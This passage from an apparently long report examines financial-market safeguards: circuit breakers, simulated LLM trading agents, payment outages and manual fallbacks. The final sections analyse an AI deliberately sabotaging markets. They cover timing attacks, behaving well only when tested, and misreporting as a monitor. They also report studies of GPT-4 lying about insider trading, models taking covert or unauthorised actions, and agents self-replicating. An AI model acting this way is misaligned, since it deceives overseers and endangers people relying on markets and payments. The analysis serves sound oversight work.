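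*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this. In the model, the most optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares. They can safely borrow only while they can sell quickly if prices fall, so they reduce their holdings when a long halt looks likely. More pessimistic investors then set the price, which makes it lower than it would be without the breaker and more volatile near the threshold.

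There is some evidence of this in real markets. On 27 October 1997, the New York Stock Exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading for 30 minutes after the Dow fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders had hurried to trade as the halt approached. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where individual shares had daily price limits. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they neared the lower one.

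Arak and Cook (1997), however, found that Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back slightly near the limit, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The 2021 review of the March 2020 halts also found little sign of a magnet effect.

The effect is hard to measure because the news that brings a market close to a threshold can also push it over. Chinese shares fell by more than 8% in a day in August 2015, when the country had no such breaker, so they might have fallen 7% in January 2016 without one. The evidence does fit the idea that the length of a halt matters. The breakers in China and in New York in 1997 could close the market for the day after a fairly small further fall, whereas in March 2020 American investors expected trading to resume in 15 minutes. The current 20% threshold might attract selling in the same way, but the S&P 500 has never reached it under these rules.

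### Markets without a common halt

Spot currency trading has no central exchange. Banks and trading firms deal with each other directly and on many separate platforms, so nobody can pause the whole market. If one platform stopped trading, its customers would mostly trade elsewhere.

Futures on US government bonds have automatic pauses, but no rule halts trading in the bonds themselves across all platforms, and the SEC's power to suspend trading for up to 90 days doesn't cover them. Some crypto exchanges have their own safeguards, but a pause at one doesn't bind the others, where forced sales can continue at any hour.

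Even shares lose much of their protection at night. The price bands and the S&P 500 breaker operate only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. Index futures have a 7% limit overnight, but individual shares have no common price band. Overnight platforms are also more fragile. On 5 August 2024, orders overwhelmed the American platform Blue Ocean during a worldwide fall in share prices. South Korean brokers, whose customers trade American shares on it during the Korean day, had to cancel trades worth about 630 billion won ($460 million).

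A halt in one market can make matters worse in another that stays open. When sterling collapsed on 7 October 2016, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures. Some firms relied on the futures price to decide what prices to offer in the spot market. The BIS report on the episode concluded that the pauses might have led these firms to withdraw, leaving fewer buyers in the spot market.

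### Testing the controls on AI traders

Most evidence about these safeguards comes from markets where people and ordinary programs trade. Wang and Saxena tested how well the safeguards would contain traders that use language models. They first reviewed 15 published designs, none of which described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to finish reasoning. Code was available for seven, and none of it enforced a limit on losses or holdings independently of the model. The designs are research prototypes, and a broker's own limits would still apply if someone connected one to a real account.

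Wang and Saxena then gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and a range of recent price changes. In half the cases they added an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything.

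Hundreds of agents that followed these decisions then traded a single stock, priced at $100, in a simulated market. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is how long one widely used design takes. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100. The experiment included three shocks: the false headline, a moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a larger sale that caused a crash like the one in 2010.

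The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that acted like DeepSeek:

| Control | False headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's price bands and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents stop after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents must find a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
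| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The 400 agents together owned 120,000 shares, the same number as in the moderate sale. Without agents in the market, that sale lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered it far more because they all sold within about four minutes, before enough buyers arrived.

The exchange never paused trading in 300 runs of the headline test with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average price fell along with the market, and the band moved down with it. In the 2010-sized crash, the market paused twice per run on average, which reduced the damage but did not undo the part the agents had added.

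The real price bands might work slightly better than the simulated ones. Wang and Saxena describe a simulated band that follows the five-minute average price, whereas the real reference price changes only once that average has moved by 1%. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $91.80 over four minutes, the average drops to about $96.70 and the lower limit to about $91.90. The simulated price was therefore close to the limit, and a reference price that lagged a little more might have triggered some pauses.

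The automatic freeze worked much better, partly because it was far more sensitive. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually far within one minute. With the simulation's settings, a drop of roughly 20 cents triggered it. It also caused false alarms, stopping 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold by two thirds reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 while still preventing most of the damage.

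The type of loss limit also mattered. Stopping an agent once it had lost 3% helped. But when the limit sold the agent's shares at that point, each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. Many investors use stop-loss orders of this kind to protect themselves.

Checking for a second source stopped the agents from acting on the false headline, but only if the check was reliable. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the share price still crashed in 88% of runs. Without the check, the models were inconsistent at spotting false news. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the false report of an attack on the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini often recognised the hoax when the report named Barack Obama, and sold in 28% of cases. It sold in 96% after Wang and Saxena replaced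 his name with "the President".

The simulated share was thinly traded, and crashing a more heavily traded one takes more agents. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough. That is about 1% of the over 150,000 accounts with AI agents that Robinhood reported by September 2026, but those agents would all have to own the same share and rely on similar models. Timing matters too. When each agent followed its own schedule, taking between one and ten minutes per decision, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 still did in 97%.

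None of these agents tried to avoid the controls. The traders who brought the price back were not AI agents and never had to stop trading. A freeze on AI orders would help less in a market where most of the bargain hunters were also AI agents.

### The Bank of England's proposal

The freeze in Wang and Saxena's experiment works inside each trading system. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has suggested studying a control for the whole market. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, she said the Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore "whether guardrails are needed". She compared them to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

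She was proposing research, but some coverage made it sound further advanced. Computer Weekly's headline was *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, although kill switches were one of several possible remedies in the speech. Another was to design trading agents whose goals take account of public policy, an idea she had already raised in an April letter, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

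The speech was still a change of position. Seers (2026) notes that British regulators had insisted for years that existing rules were enough to deal with AI. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach".

Breeden did not say what would trigger the new control, who would operate it or what legal power they would use. If falling prices triggered it, it would resemble the American breaker and could be useful, because Britain has no equivalent. But it would share that breaker's weaknesses. It would not stop currency trading unless many platforms in several countries agreed to halt together, and investment funds would be unable to sell shares to meet margin calls during a halt.

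A control aimed only at AI would need a way to identify AI orders. British and EU rules already require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but these records don't show whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same underlying model. With a register of models, a regulator who discovered a fault in one could order every firm using it to stop trading. If the model was widely used, this could deepen a crash, because it would also stop any of those firms that were buying.

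Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), though that could mean switching off AI systems directly instead of halting a market. The Bank has since helped the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, draw up 12 practices for using AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that they cover testing and incident management. These practices would help a firm decide when to use its own kill switch, but not help a regulator decide when to stop every firm's systems.

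## Can payments and settlement be run by hand, moved elsewhere or reversed?

People can handle the most important payments by hand or on a backup system for a day or so, but they could not run today's share market that way. In past outages, computers were usually doing most of the work again within days, and until then a central bank or parent company often lent money to cover the cash that was stuck. A mistaken entry is easiest to reverse while the money is still inside one institution. Once the money has left, getting it back depends on the recipient returning it or a court ordering its return.

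### When clerks could not keep up

In the 1960s, American brokers settled trades on paper. The seller's broker delivered a signed share certificate to the buyer's broker, who sent it to a bank that recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Few certificates covered more than 100 shares, so a sale of 500 usually required five. *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) describes a process of up to 68 steps, in which a mistake at any step could delay the trade.

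The NYSE traded about 5 million shares a day in 1965, and a study it commissioned that year forecast 10 million by 1975. Trading reached 10 million in 1967 and passed 12 million in 1968. Brokers fell days or weeks behind. In May 1968, Lehman Brothers found it was holding $473 million of securities whose owners it couldn't identify, and owed its clients another $219 million of securities that it couldn't find. By December, brokers had $4.12 billion of late deliveries.

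Brokers hired about 6,000 extra clerks in 18 months, bringing the total to 28,000, but the NYSE estimated that they needed 9,000 more. Half the clerks left each year, and their inexperienced replacements made mistakes that others had to trace. So the exchanges reduced the incoming work by closing 90 minutes early for nine days in the summer of 1967 and for six weeks in early 1968. From June until the end of 1968, all American share markets closed on Wednesdays.

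An average of 17.6 billion shares were traded each day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). That is nearly 1,500 times the NYSE's 1968 average, but the 2025 figure covers every American trading venue, and about half of the trading took place off the exchanges. On the NYSE alone, daily trading now commonly exceeds 2 billion shares, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, more than 160 times the 1968 figure.

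In 1968 there was one clerk for roughly every 430 shares traded on the NYSE each day. At that rate, 17.6 billion shares a day would need 41 million clerks, about a quarter of the American workforce. The clerks also processed trades from other markets, so the real number might be half that. Modern clerks would only have to change entries in the Depository Trust Company's books instead of moving certificates. But those books are kept on computers, and without the computers the clerks would have no record of who owned what.

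Computers eventually solved the problem, but they made it worse at first. Some brokers stopped keeping manual records as soon as a new system started, and a few dismissed their most experienced clerks. When the system failed, they had gaps in their records and nobody who could fill them. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that didn't work, had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts by late 1968, and never recovered. More than 160 brokerage firms disappeared, half of them through mergers, according to the magazine Financial History (2025). Falling share prices in 1969 and 1970 were also a large part of the cause.

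By the crash of October 1987, brokers could no longer go back to paper. In the Los Angeles Times' *Computers Sped Trades Despite Crisis Volume*, the head of operations at Prudential-Bache said nobody on Wall Street could cope without the computer. Few bank employees today have ever settled a trade without a computer.

### Five outages

Later failures show what institutions do when the computers stop:

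| Event | What failed | How long | What people used instead | Who supplied cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York, November 1985 | Software for delivering US government bonds | About a day and a half | Nothing, until staff repaired it | The New York Fed lent $22.6 billion overnight |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Offices, computer centres and telephone lines in lower Manhattan | Days to weeks | Backup sites and couriers | The Fed lent about $45 billion on 12 September and temporarily bought over $80 billion of securities on 14 September |
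| ION, January 2023 | Software that brokers use to process futures and options trades | A week or more | Spreadsheets and manual entry | No emergency lender needed |
| ICBC Financial Services, November 2023 | A broker's systems for settling US government bond trades | Several days or more | Couriers and other firms' systems | Its Chinese parent bank |
| T2 and T2S, February 2025 | The euro area's systems for large payments and securities | 8 to 10 hours | A backup system for critical payments | Banks could borrow against collateral |

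Bank of New York delivered government bonds for Wall Street brokers. When a seller sent it bonds over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve automatically took the price from the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank normally got the money back soon after by sending the bonds on to the buyer. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) explains that newly installed software failed when it reached 32,000 transactions, damaging the bank's database. The bank could no longer tell the Fed where to send the bonds, but bonds kept arriving and the Fed kept taking the money for them from the bank's account.

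By 2:15 p.m. on 21 November, the bank had overdrawn its account by more than $20 billion. The New York Fed kept its payment system open until 2:15 the next morning, then lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank fully secured the loan with the bonds it was holding and its own assets. At 7.5% interest, one night cost about $4.7 million.

The next morning the bank ran up another $2 billion overdraft, and the Fed stopped accepting bonds on its behalf for about 90 minutes. Other firms then became less willing and less able to deliver bonds to each other. Lending to the bank had caused less disruption than refusing the bonds, but this was an unusually easy case for lending because the bank was solvent and the bonds were excellent collateral. Ennis and Price also warn that banks that expect such loans have less reason to spend money on reliable systems.

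In September 2001 the same bank lost its two main centres for processing bond trades. An executive at the clearing house for government bonds told Time that he had to send records of $400 billion of trades to the bank by taxi. Late deliveries of government bonds rose from under $2 billion a day before the attacks to about $190 billion a day in the week to 19 September. Many firms lost track of what they had received, so they couldn't deliver it to anyone else.

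The two attacks of 2023 used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack on ION, a software company, affected 42 of its customers, and some brokers had to work out their clients' positions by hand. Exchanges and clearing houses kept working, but the brokers couldn't send complete figures to the American futures regulator, the CFTC, which postponed its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks.

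ICBC Financial Services is the American brokerage arm of China's largest bank. When the attack disconnected it from BNY Mellon, as Bank of New York's parent is now called, it temporarily owed BNY $9 billion for trades it could not settle. That was many times its capital, and its Chinese parent had to send it money. Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

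The taxi and the USB stick both replaced a broken communications link, and a working computer at the other end still did the processing. This is much easier than settling trades by hand, but it requires someone else's system to be intact and able to read the data. The less that has failed, the better the chance of finding such a system.

### Which payments go first?

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks run T2 for large payments and T2S for securities. On 27 February 2025, a piece of storage hardware and its standby both failed. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, staff first suspected a database fault. They delayed the move to a second site while they checked, presumably because the copy of the database there might have had the same damage.

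The ECB's *T2 business continuity management* says the second site should be running within two hours of a failure. The regulator ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) says T2S failed at 8:07 a.m. and T2 at 10:15 a.m., and both came back after 6 p.m. The ECB's report says T2 was down for about ten hours and T2S for about eight, but ESMA's times imply about eight hours for T2 and ten for T2S.

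During the outage, central banks told commercial banks to keep sending payments, which waited in a queue, according to Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion euro payment system* (2025). An emergency channel remained open for the most critical payments. Some payments can't wait for repairs. For example, a firm that misses a margin call may be in default even if it has plenty of money in the stopped system.

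A small share of the payments in T2 accounts for nearly all the value. T2 handles about 431,000 euro payments on an average day. About 40,000 of them (9.2%) are for more than €1 million, and over 70% are for €50,000 or less. Even if every payment between those amounts were for €1 million, the 40,000 largest would still make up about 94% of the value. If typing and checking each of these large payments took three minutes, 200 people could enter them all in a ten-hour day.

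The other 391,000 payments would have to wait, and they matter more to most people. Half of all T2 payments are for less than €6,770. The 2025 outage delayed salaries and welfare payments, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. Central banks can therefore protect the financial system for a day, but many households would still be waiting for their money.

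The backup system, ECONS II, runs on separate equipment in a different region and can operate for several days. When a bank submits a payment, its central bank has to agree that the payment is critical enough. Accounts start at zero, according to *ECONS II* (2024), a guide from the Dutch central bank (DNB). This is probably because copying balances from a broken system could let banks spend the same money twice.

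A bank that needs to pay a €200 million margin call through ECONS II must therefore transfer cash from elsewhere or borrow it against collateral, such as bonds. But banks move many of their bonds through T2S, which was also down that day, and the ECB says this delayed some of the collateral. Since June 2025, a new collateral system has let banks set some collateral aside in advance, which automatically provides them with cash in ECONS II during an emergency. The ECB also scheduled a trial with real payments for 11 March 2026, with participation compulsory for the most important banks (ECB, 2026).

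Such trials matter because backups can fail too. When the euro area's previous payment system broke down in October 2020, its contingency modules didn't work, and the switch to another site wasn't complete until about 10:30 p.m., according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed*.

The Bank of England's large-value payment system failed for about nine hours in October 2014. Staff made the most important payments by hand, and the Bank kept the system open until 8 p.m. All of the roughly 143,000 delayed payments, worth £289 billion in total, settled the same day.

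If only one bank loses its connection, its staff can type payments into a T2 web page, or the national central bank can enter them for the bank. This would work for hours or days at a bank with a few hundred payments a day, but it would be much harder at one with tens of thousands.

Cleanup after the 2025 outage took longer than the outage itself. Securities depositories sent out the day's reports many hours late, so banks and brokers didn't know what they had received and failed to make further deliveries over the next few days. The missing money and securities also disrupted settlement in other currencies. ESMA said regulators agreed not to impose the usual fines for late deliveries due on 27 and 28 February. Four days after the outage, the depository Clearstream (2025) was still entering some completed transactions in its own books by hand.

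### Ireland without its main banks

Ireland did without its main banks for much longer. From 1 May until 17 November 1970, a pay dispute kept the banks that held most of the country's deposits shut. Customers couldn't withdraw money or have cheques cleared, but they kept writing cheques. A shopkeeper who accepted a £20 cheque might use it to pay a supplier, who could pass it on again.

In a 1978 study of the closure, the economist Antoin Murphy found that this worked surprisingly well. About £5 billion of cheques had built up by the time the banks reopened, and clearing them took until early the next year. The economy kept growing, though more slowly than before. Murphy gave much of the credit to the owners of Ireland's shops and roughly 11,000 pubs, who knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. They also took in banknotes every day, which they could use to cash cheques.

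Several conditions made this possible. The Irish had practice from 1966, when a similar dispute closed the banks for about three months. Some smaller banks stayed open, as did banks in Britain that many Irish companies used for foreign trade. The closed banks still had accurate records, and people expected them to honour good cheques when they reopened.

Trust would be harder to rely on today. Many people no longer have a chequebook, and a supermarket cashier or an online shop doesn't know whether a customer can pay. A household that spends €600 a week would write nearly €17,000 of cheques over the 28 weeks of the Irish closure. If its wages also arrived as cheques, it might owe almost nothing overall, but shops couldn't check that.

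Small communities could probably keep some local trade going with cash, written IOUs and shop credit. Governments could help by guaranteeing part of any losses on the IOUs and credit. But a clearing house can't accept uncleared cheques for a €200 million margin call, so the Irish method wouldn't keep financial markets open. It would also work less well if a computer failure had destroyed the banks' records, because nobody would know which cheques the banks would eventually honour.

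### Getting a final payment back

Settlement finality makes it hard to reverse payments, but without it banks would take a much bigger risk when they spent money they had received from other banks. Suppose bank A pays B $100 million at 10 a.m., and B uses the money to pay C at 11. If A went bankrupt that afternoon and its creditors could cancel the first payment, B would be $100 million short. B might then fail too, even though it had waited for A's money to arrive before spending it.

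In some European countries, a bankruptcy used to take effect from the start of the day on which a court declared it. A payment made at 10 a.m. could therefore become invalid if the court declared the payer bankrupt at 4 p.m. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for the payment and settlement systems it covers.

Getting money back after a final payment therefore requires a new payment in the opposite direction, and the simplest way to get one is to ask for it. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's British bank accidentally repeated payments from its business customers, using its own money, and sent about £130 million to some 75,000 people and companies. It had to ask the recipients' banks for help, and those banks could not easily recover money that their customers had already spent.

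If the recipient refuses, the payer can go to court. In August 2020, Citigroup meant to pay about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them that amount anyway. A judge agreed with them in February 2021, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, more than two years after the mistake. The lenders were well-known investment firms with American addresses, so Citigroup at least knew whom to sue and where to find the money.

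A freeze keeps the money in place while courts and police decide who should have it, as happened with part of the money stolen in the C&M Software theft in Brazil. It works only if someone requests it before the money is transferred again. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four working days if they have good reason to suspect fraud. This is much cheaper than recovering the payment later, but it delays some honest customers' payments.

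An entry that stays inside one bank is easier to reverse. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to the *Financial Times*, a screening check had blocked the original payments, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount box already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete. Both this employee and a second who checked the entry missed the mistake. A third noticed it about 90 minutes after the bank processed the entry.

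Citigroup reversed the $81 trillion credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. It didn't need a court or another bank's consent, because the error was only in its own books. Nor could it have paid the money out. Fedwire's limit of $10 billion per transfer meant that sending it would have taken over 8,100 transfers, and the Federal Reserve would have rejected them once Citigroup's funds ran out. A mistaken credit of $81,000 would have passed those checks. The mistake happened because someone was doing by hand a job normally done by computer, using a screen that few people knew well.

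### Cancelling a day of nickel trades

Trades are usually easier to undo than payments because a trade settles some time after it is made. Until then, an exchange whose rules allow it can cancel the trade without having to recover any securities or metal. The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled trades on a very large scale in March 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears of a nickel shortage, and the Chinese producer Tsingshan had bet heavily on lower prices. Nickel closed at about $48,000 a tonne on 7 March and passed $100,000 early the next morning, as traders who had bet on lower prices rushed to buy. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. It later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion, and kept the nickel market closed until 16 March.

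The LME's clearing house would have had to demand about $19.7 billion of extra margin at the morning's prices. The LME believed that several of its members would have defaulted, which could have spread losses to other members. Cancelling the trades restored the previous day's prices and made those margin calls unnecessary.

But it also took profits from everyone who had sold at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott claimed $456 million in compensation and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million. English courts sided with the LME in 2023 and 2024 because its rules gave it wide powers to keep the market orderly. Many traders avoided LME nickel for months afterwards. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million, partly because the junior staff on duty that night had switched off limits on price moves without understanding why prices were rising so fast.

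So an exchange can cancel a morning's trades if it acts before they settle and is willing to choose who loses. But as with cancelled share trades, a trader who had already sold the nickel to a factory under a separate contract would still have to deliver it. The American move to one-day settlement also leaves exchanges less time to decide.

### Could another bank take over?

If a bank can't repair its own systems quickly, another bank might serve its customers. In her speech in June, Sarah Breeden asked whether regulated firms need "enhanced recovery options" for their core systems. She noted that deposit insurance gives customers access to their money when a bank fails financially, and asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack. She suggested that important firms might also need a completely separate backup, or the ability to rebuild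 their systems quickly on empty machines.

Her example was Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which the country's central bank launched in December 2022, when Russian attacks were causing long blackouts. Banks equipped selected branches with generators, backup communications and extra cash so that some in each area would stay open. More than 2,000 branches eventually joined.

Power Banking shows that competing banks can share the work of keeping services open during a war, but it mainly dealt with power and communications outages, and the banks' central records still worked. If a bank lost its records, a neighbouring branch with a generator wouldn't know how much money the bank's customers had.

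The American banking industry set up a scheme called Sheltered Harbor in 2015. Each night, participating banks copy their customers' account data in a common format and store it separately from their normal systems. If a bank can't restore its systems, another institution or a service company can use the copy to give customers basic access to their accounts.

Last night's copy doesn't include today's payments, so the substitute bank would have to limit withdrawals. Suppose a customer had £500 last night and spent £400 this morning, just before the bank failed. If the substitute allows a withdrawal of £200, the customer will be overdrawn by £100, which the bank can reclaim later. With ten million customers and a limit of £200 a week, the substitute would need up to £2 billion a week. It would probably have to borrow this from the central bank, since the failed bank couldn't send its own money.

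The substitute would also need enough staff, computers and legal authority, and the two banks would have to rehearse the takeover. Basic functions might include cash withdrawals, wages and household bills, but probably not complicated business loans or trading. This looks feasible for a small bank, but the largest banks have tens of millions of customers each, and few competitors could absorb that many overnight.

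The substitute's own systems must also be working. Breeden wants authorities to give more weight to the chance that several firms fail at once, and mentions the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in July 2024. Two banks that back each other up could both go down if they install the same faulty update on the same morning.

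## Do these safeguards still work if the failure is deliberate?

Fixed limits such as price bands and payment caps should still work if an AI causes a failure on purpose, provided the AI can't change them. Safeguards that depend on people noticing a problem, finding its cause and agreeing to stop would be weaker, because an AI could act when people would struggle to respond and hide what it was doing. Nobody has tested this against a real financial system, so the evidence comes from accidents, human crime and experiments.

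### How it would differ from an accident

Accidents mostly happen at random times. Suppose a bank's backup payment system is out of service one day in 50, and the bank is unusually short of cash one day in 20. If the two are unrelated, only one accidental fault in 1,000 will fall on a day when both are true. An AI that knew about both could wait for such a day before causing a fault, just as the attacker in Eisenbach and colleagues' study could pick a day of heavy payments.

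But an AI that waits for such a day may be replaced first. With 250 working days a year, one comes about once every four years, and AI companies now replace their models every few months. An AI that expected its successor to have different goals would have a reason to act sooner, on a less favorable day.

Disrupting several markets at once would also make recovery harder, because in most past failures some nearby system still worked. When ICBC's American broker lost its systems in 2023, couriers could carry its data to a bank whose computers were running. If AI systems disrupted share trading, currency trading and payments on the same morning, such help would be scarcer. Each market has its own halts and backups, but the same large banks supply cash to many of them, and the same few officials would have to approve emergency loans.

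A plan that involves more institutions is also easier to discover. If each of ten institutions had an independent 10% chance of noticing the preparations, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did.

Testing is much less informative if a system deliberately behaves well during tests. Suppose a trading system breaks no rules in 3,000 simulated days. If it behaves the same way in real trading, its owners can be about 95% confident that it breaks a rule on fewer than one day in 1,000. But if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even three million clean days would reveal almost nothing about what it would do with real money.

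An AI that also ran the monitoring could fail to report what it saw. Britain's FCA is building an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their wholesale trades, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The agent will draw on data sets that grow by a billion rows a day. Checking one day's new rows by hand, at one row a second, would take nearly 35,000 people working eight hours each. Ordinary software can search the data too, but staff would probably not examine a pattern that neither the software nor the agent had flagged.

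A broker, an exchange, a clearing house and a securities depository each keep their own record of a share trade, and differences between those records show up when the trade settles. This offers some protection against deliberate falsification, because an AI that falsified one set of records would usually create a mismatch with the others. The protection would be weaker if the same model helped run the checks at all four institutions.

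### Limits that don't depend on motive

The US market-wide trading halt and Fedwire's check on a sender's funds work the same way whether a mistake, a thief or an AI causes the problem. Both depend only on numerical comparisons, so an AI could not get an exception through persuasion.

Governments also keep their legal powers. A court can freeze an account, a central bank can refuse a payment, and regulators can close a stock market, all without first proving what an AI intended. As with sanctions, an AI could not enforce a competing order unless it controlled or deceived the officials who enforce such orders.

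Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, are more pessimistic about regulation. Supervisors normally influence a bank by threatening fines, reputational damage or the loss of managers' bonuses, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that these penalties don't deter an algorithm. The supervisor tries to control the bank while the bank has to control its AI, whose decisions it often can't explain. They add that after a failure it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, the supplier or the model's developers were responsible.

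This is a good argument against relying on deterrence, but a price band works without deterring anyone. Fines still affect the managers who can switch an AI off. And some language models do respond to rules, at least when they play a human role. In *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues had models act as the chief executive of a financial firm who could take customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Regulation affected the models' choices in the direction economic theory predicts, though the size of the effect varied. The models may have been imitating how an executive would respond to regulation, so a system with hidden goals might not respond the same way.

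### Someone has to decide to stop

Most other safeguards require a person to recognise an emergency, but serious computer problems are common in finance. According to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026), the European Banking Authority received nearly 5,500 reports of major IT incidents from financial firms between January 2025 and the end of September 2026. That is about nine a day. The total covers all kinds of IT failures and cyberattacks, and a deliberate failure by an AI would at first look like another such incident.

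Suppose that closing a country's markets for a day would cost £1 billion, and that an attack nobody stopped would cost £50 billion. Closing the markets is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. But if only 0.1% of serious alarms turn out to be attacks, officials would be right to wait for more evidence after any single alarm. Collecting that evidence takes time, and an AI trying to stay hidden might tamper with it.

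Smaller measures are easier to justify. If pausing one firm's trading costs £10 million and would stop the same attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that attack is above 0.02%. An official could reasonably pause that firm after a single alarm while leaving the market open. This works best when the attack starts at one firm. If it started at fifty, officials might have to pause so many firms that they would effectively be closing the market.

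Fear of blame also affects the decision to close a market. An official who closes it because of a false alarm causes an obvious and immediate loss, while one who waits can say the evidence was unclear. The London Metal Exchange spent about two years defending its cancellation of nickel trades in court before it won.

To remove some of the delay, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest in their Systemic Risk Centre article that the authorities could lend automatically while private AI systems are still deciding whether to join a run, and that the authorities' own AI could query the banks' AI directly. Automatic lending would help in an ordinary panic, when sound banks need cash quickly. In a deliberate attack, it could send money to the wrong place before anyone understood what was happening, and it would give AI a part in the emergency response as well as in the market.

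### Would an AI hide what it was doing?

In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The model's manager told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information, but it bought the shares in about three quarters of runs. It gave its manager a false reason for the trade in roughly nine out of ten of those runs.

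Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, but Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had designed the experiment to put it under pressure. The illegal profit went to the firm, so GPT-4 behaved more like a dishonest employee than a system seeking power for itself. It also wrote about the tip in its private reasoning, which a monitor could have read. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Training can make such behaviour much rarer. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that a user needed. The share of tests in which the models took such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that they behaved better when they recognised this. Their behaviour may therefore have improved less in real use than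 in the tests.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites a May study by the research organisation METR. METR concluded that the leading AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without approval, but could not do so robustly.

*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which shows that many agents can act jointly without authorisation. Models in such tests are supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI would act while managing a bank's payments. It is stronger evidence that models don't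 always follow instructions about which systems to leave alone.

### The same suppliers for trading and defence

Like British firms, financial firms in other countries and regulators themselves rely on a few cloud and AI companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found in a worldwide survey that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Among regulators, 24% used no such models and 48% used OpenAI's, which is nearly two thirds of those that used any.

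The percentages for firms add up to more than 100, so at least a third of firms use both OpenAI and Google. Using both would help in an emergency only if one company's model could take over the other's work. A bank that uses one model to write code and another to answer customers has no backup for either. But a firm that uses OpenAI's models only to summarise documents could manage without them for a week.

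This concentration makes stopping an AI more disruptive. If a regulator suspected a widely used model of sabotaging trades, switching it off everywhere might also stop fraud checks, customer service and software repairs at hundreds of firms. Security teams that used the same model to look for intruders would lose it just when they most needed to know what had happened. If the regulator left it on, those teams would be relying on the model to investigate its own suspected sabotage.

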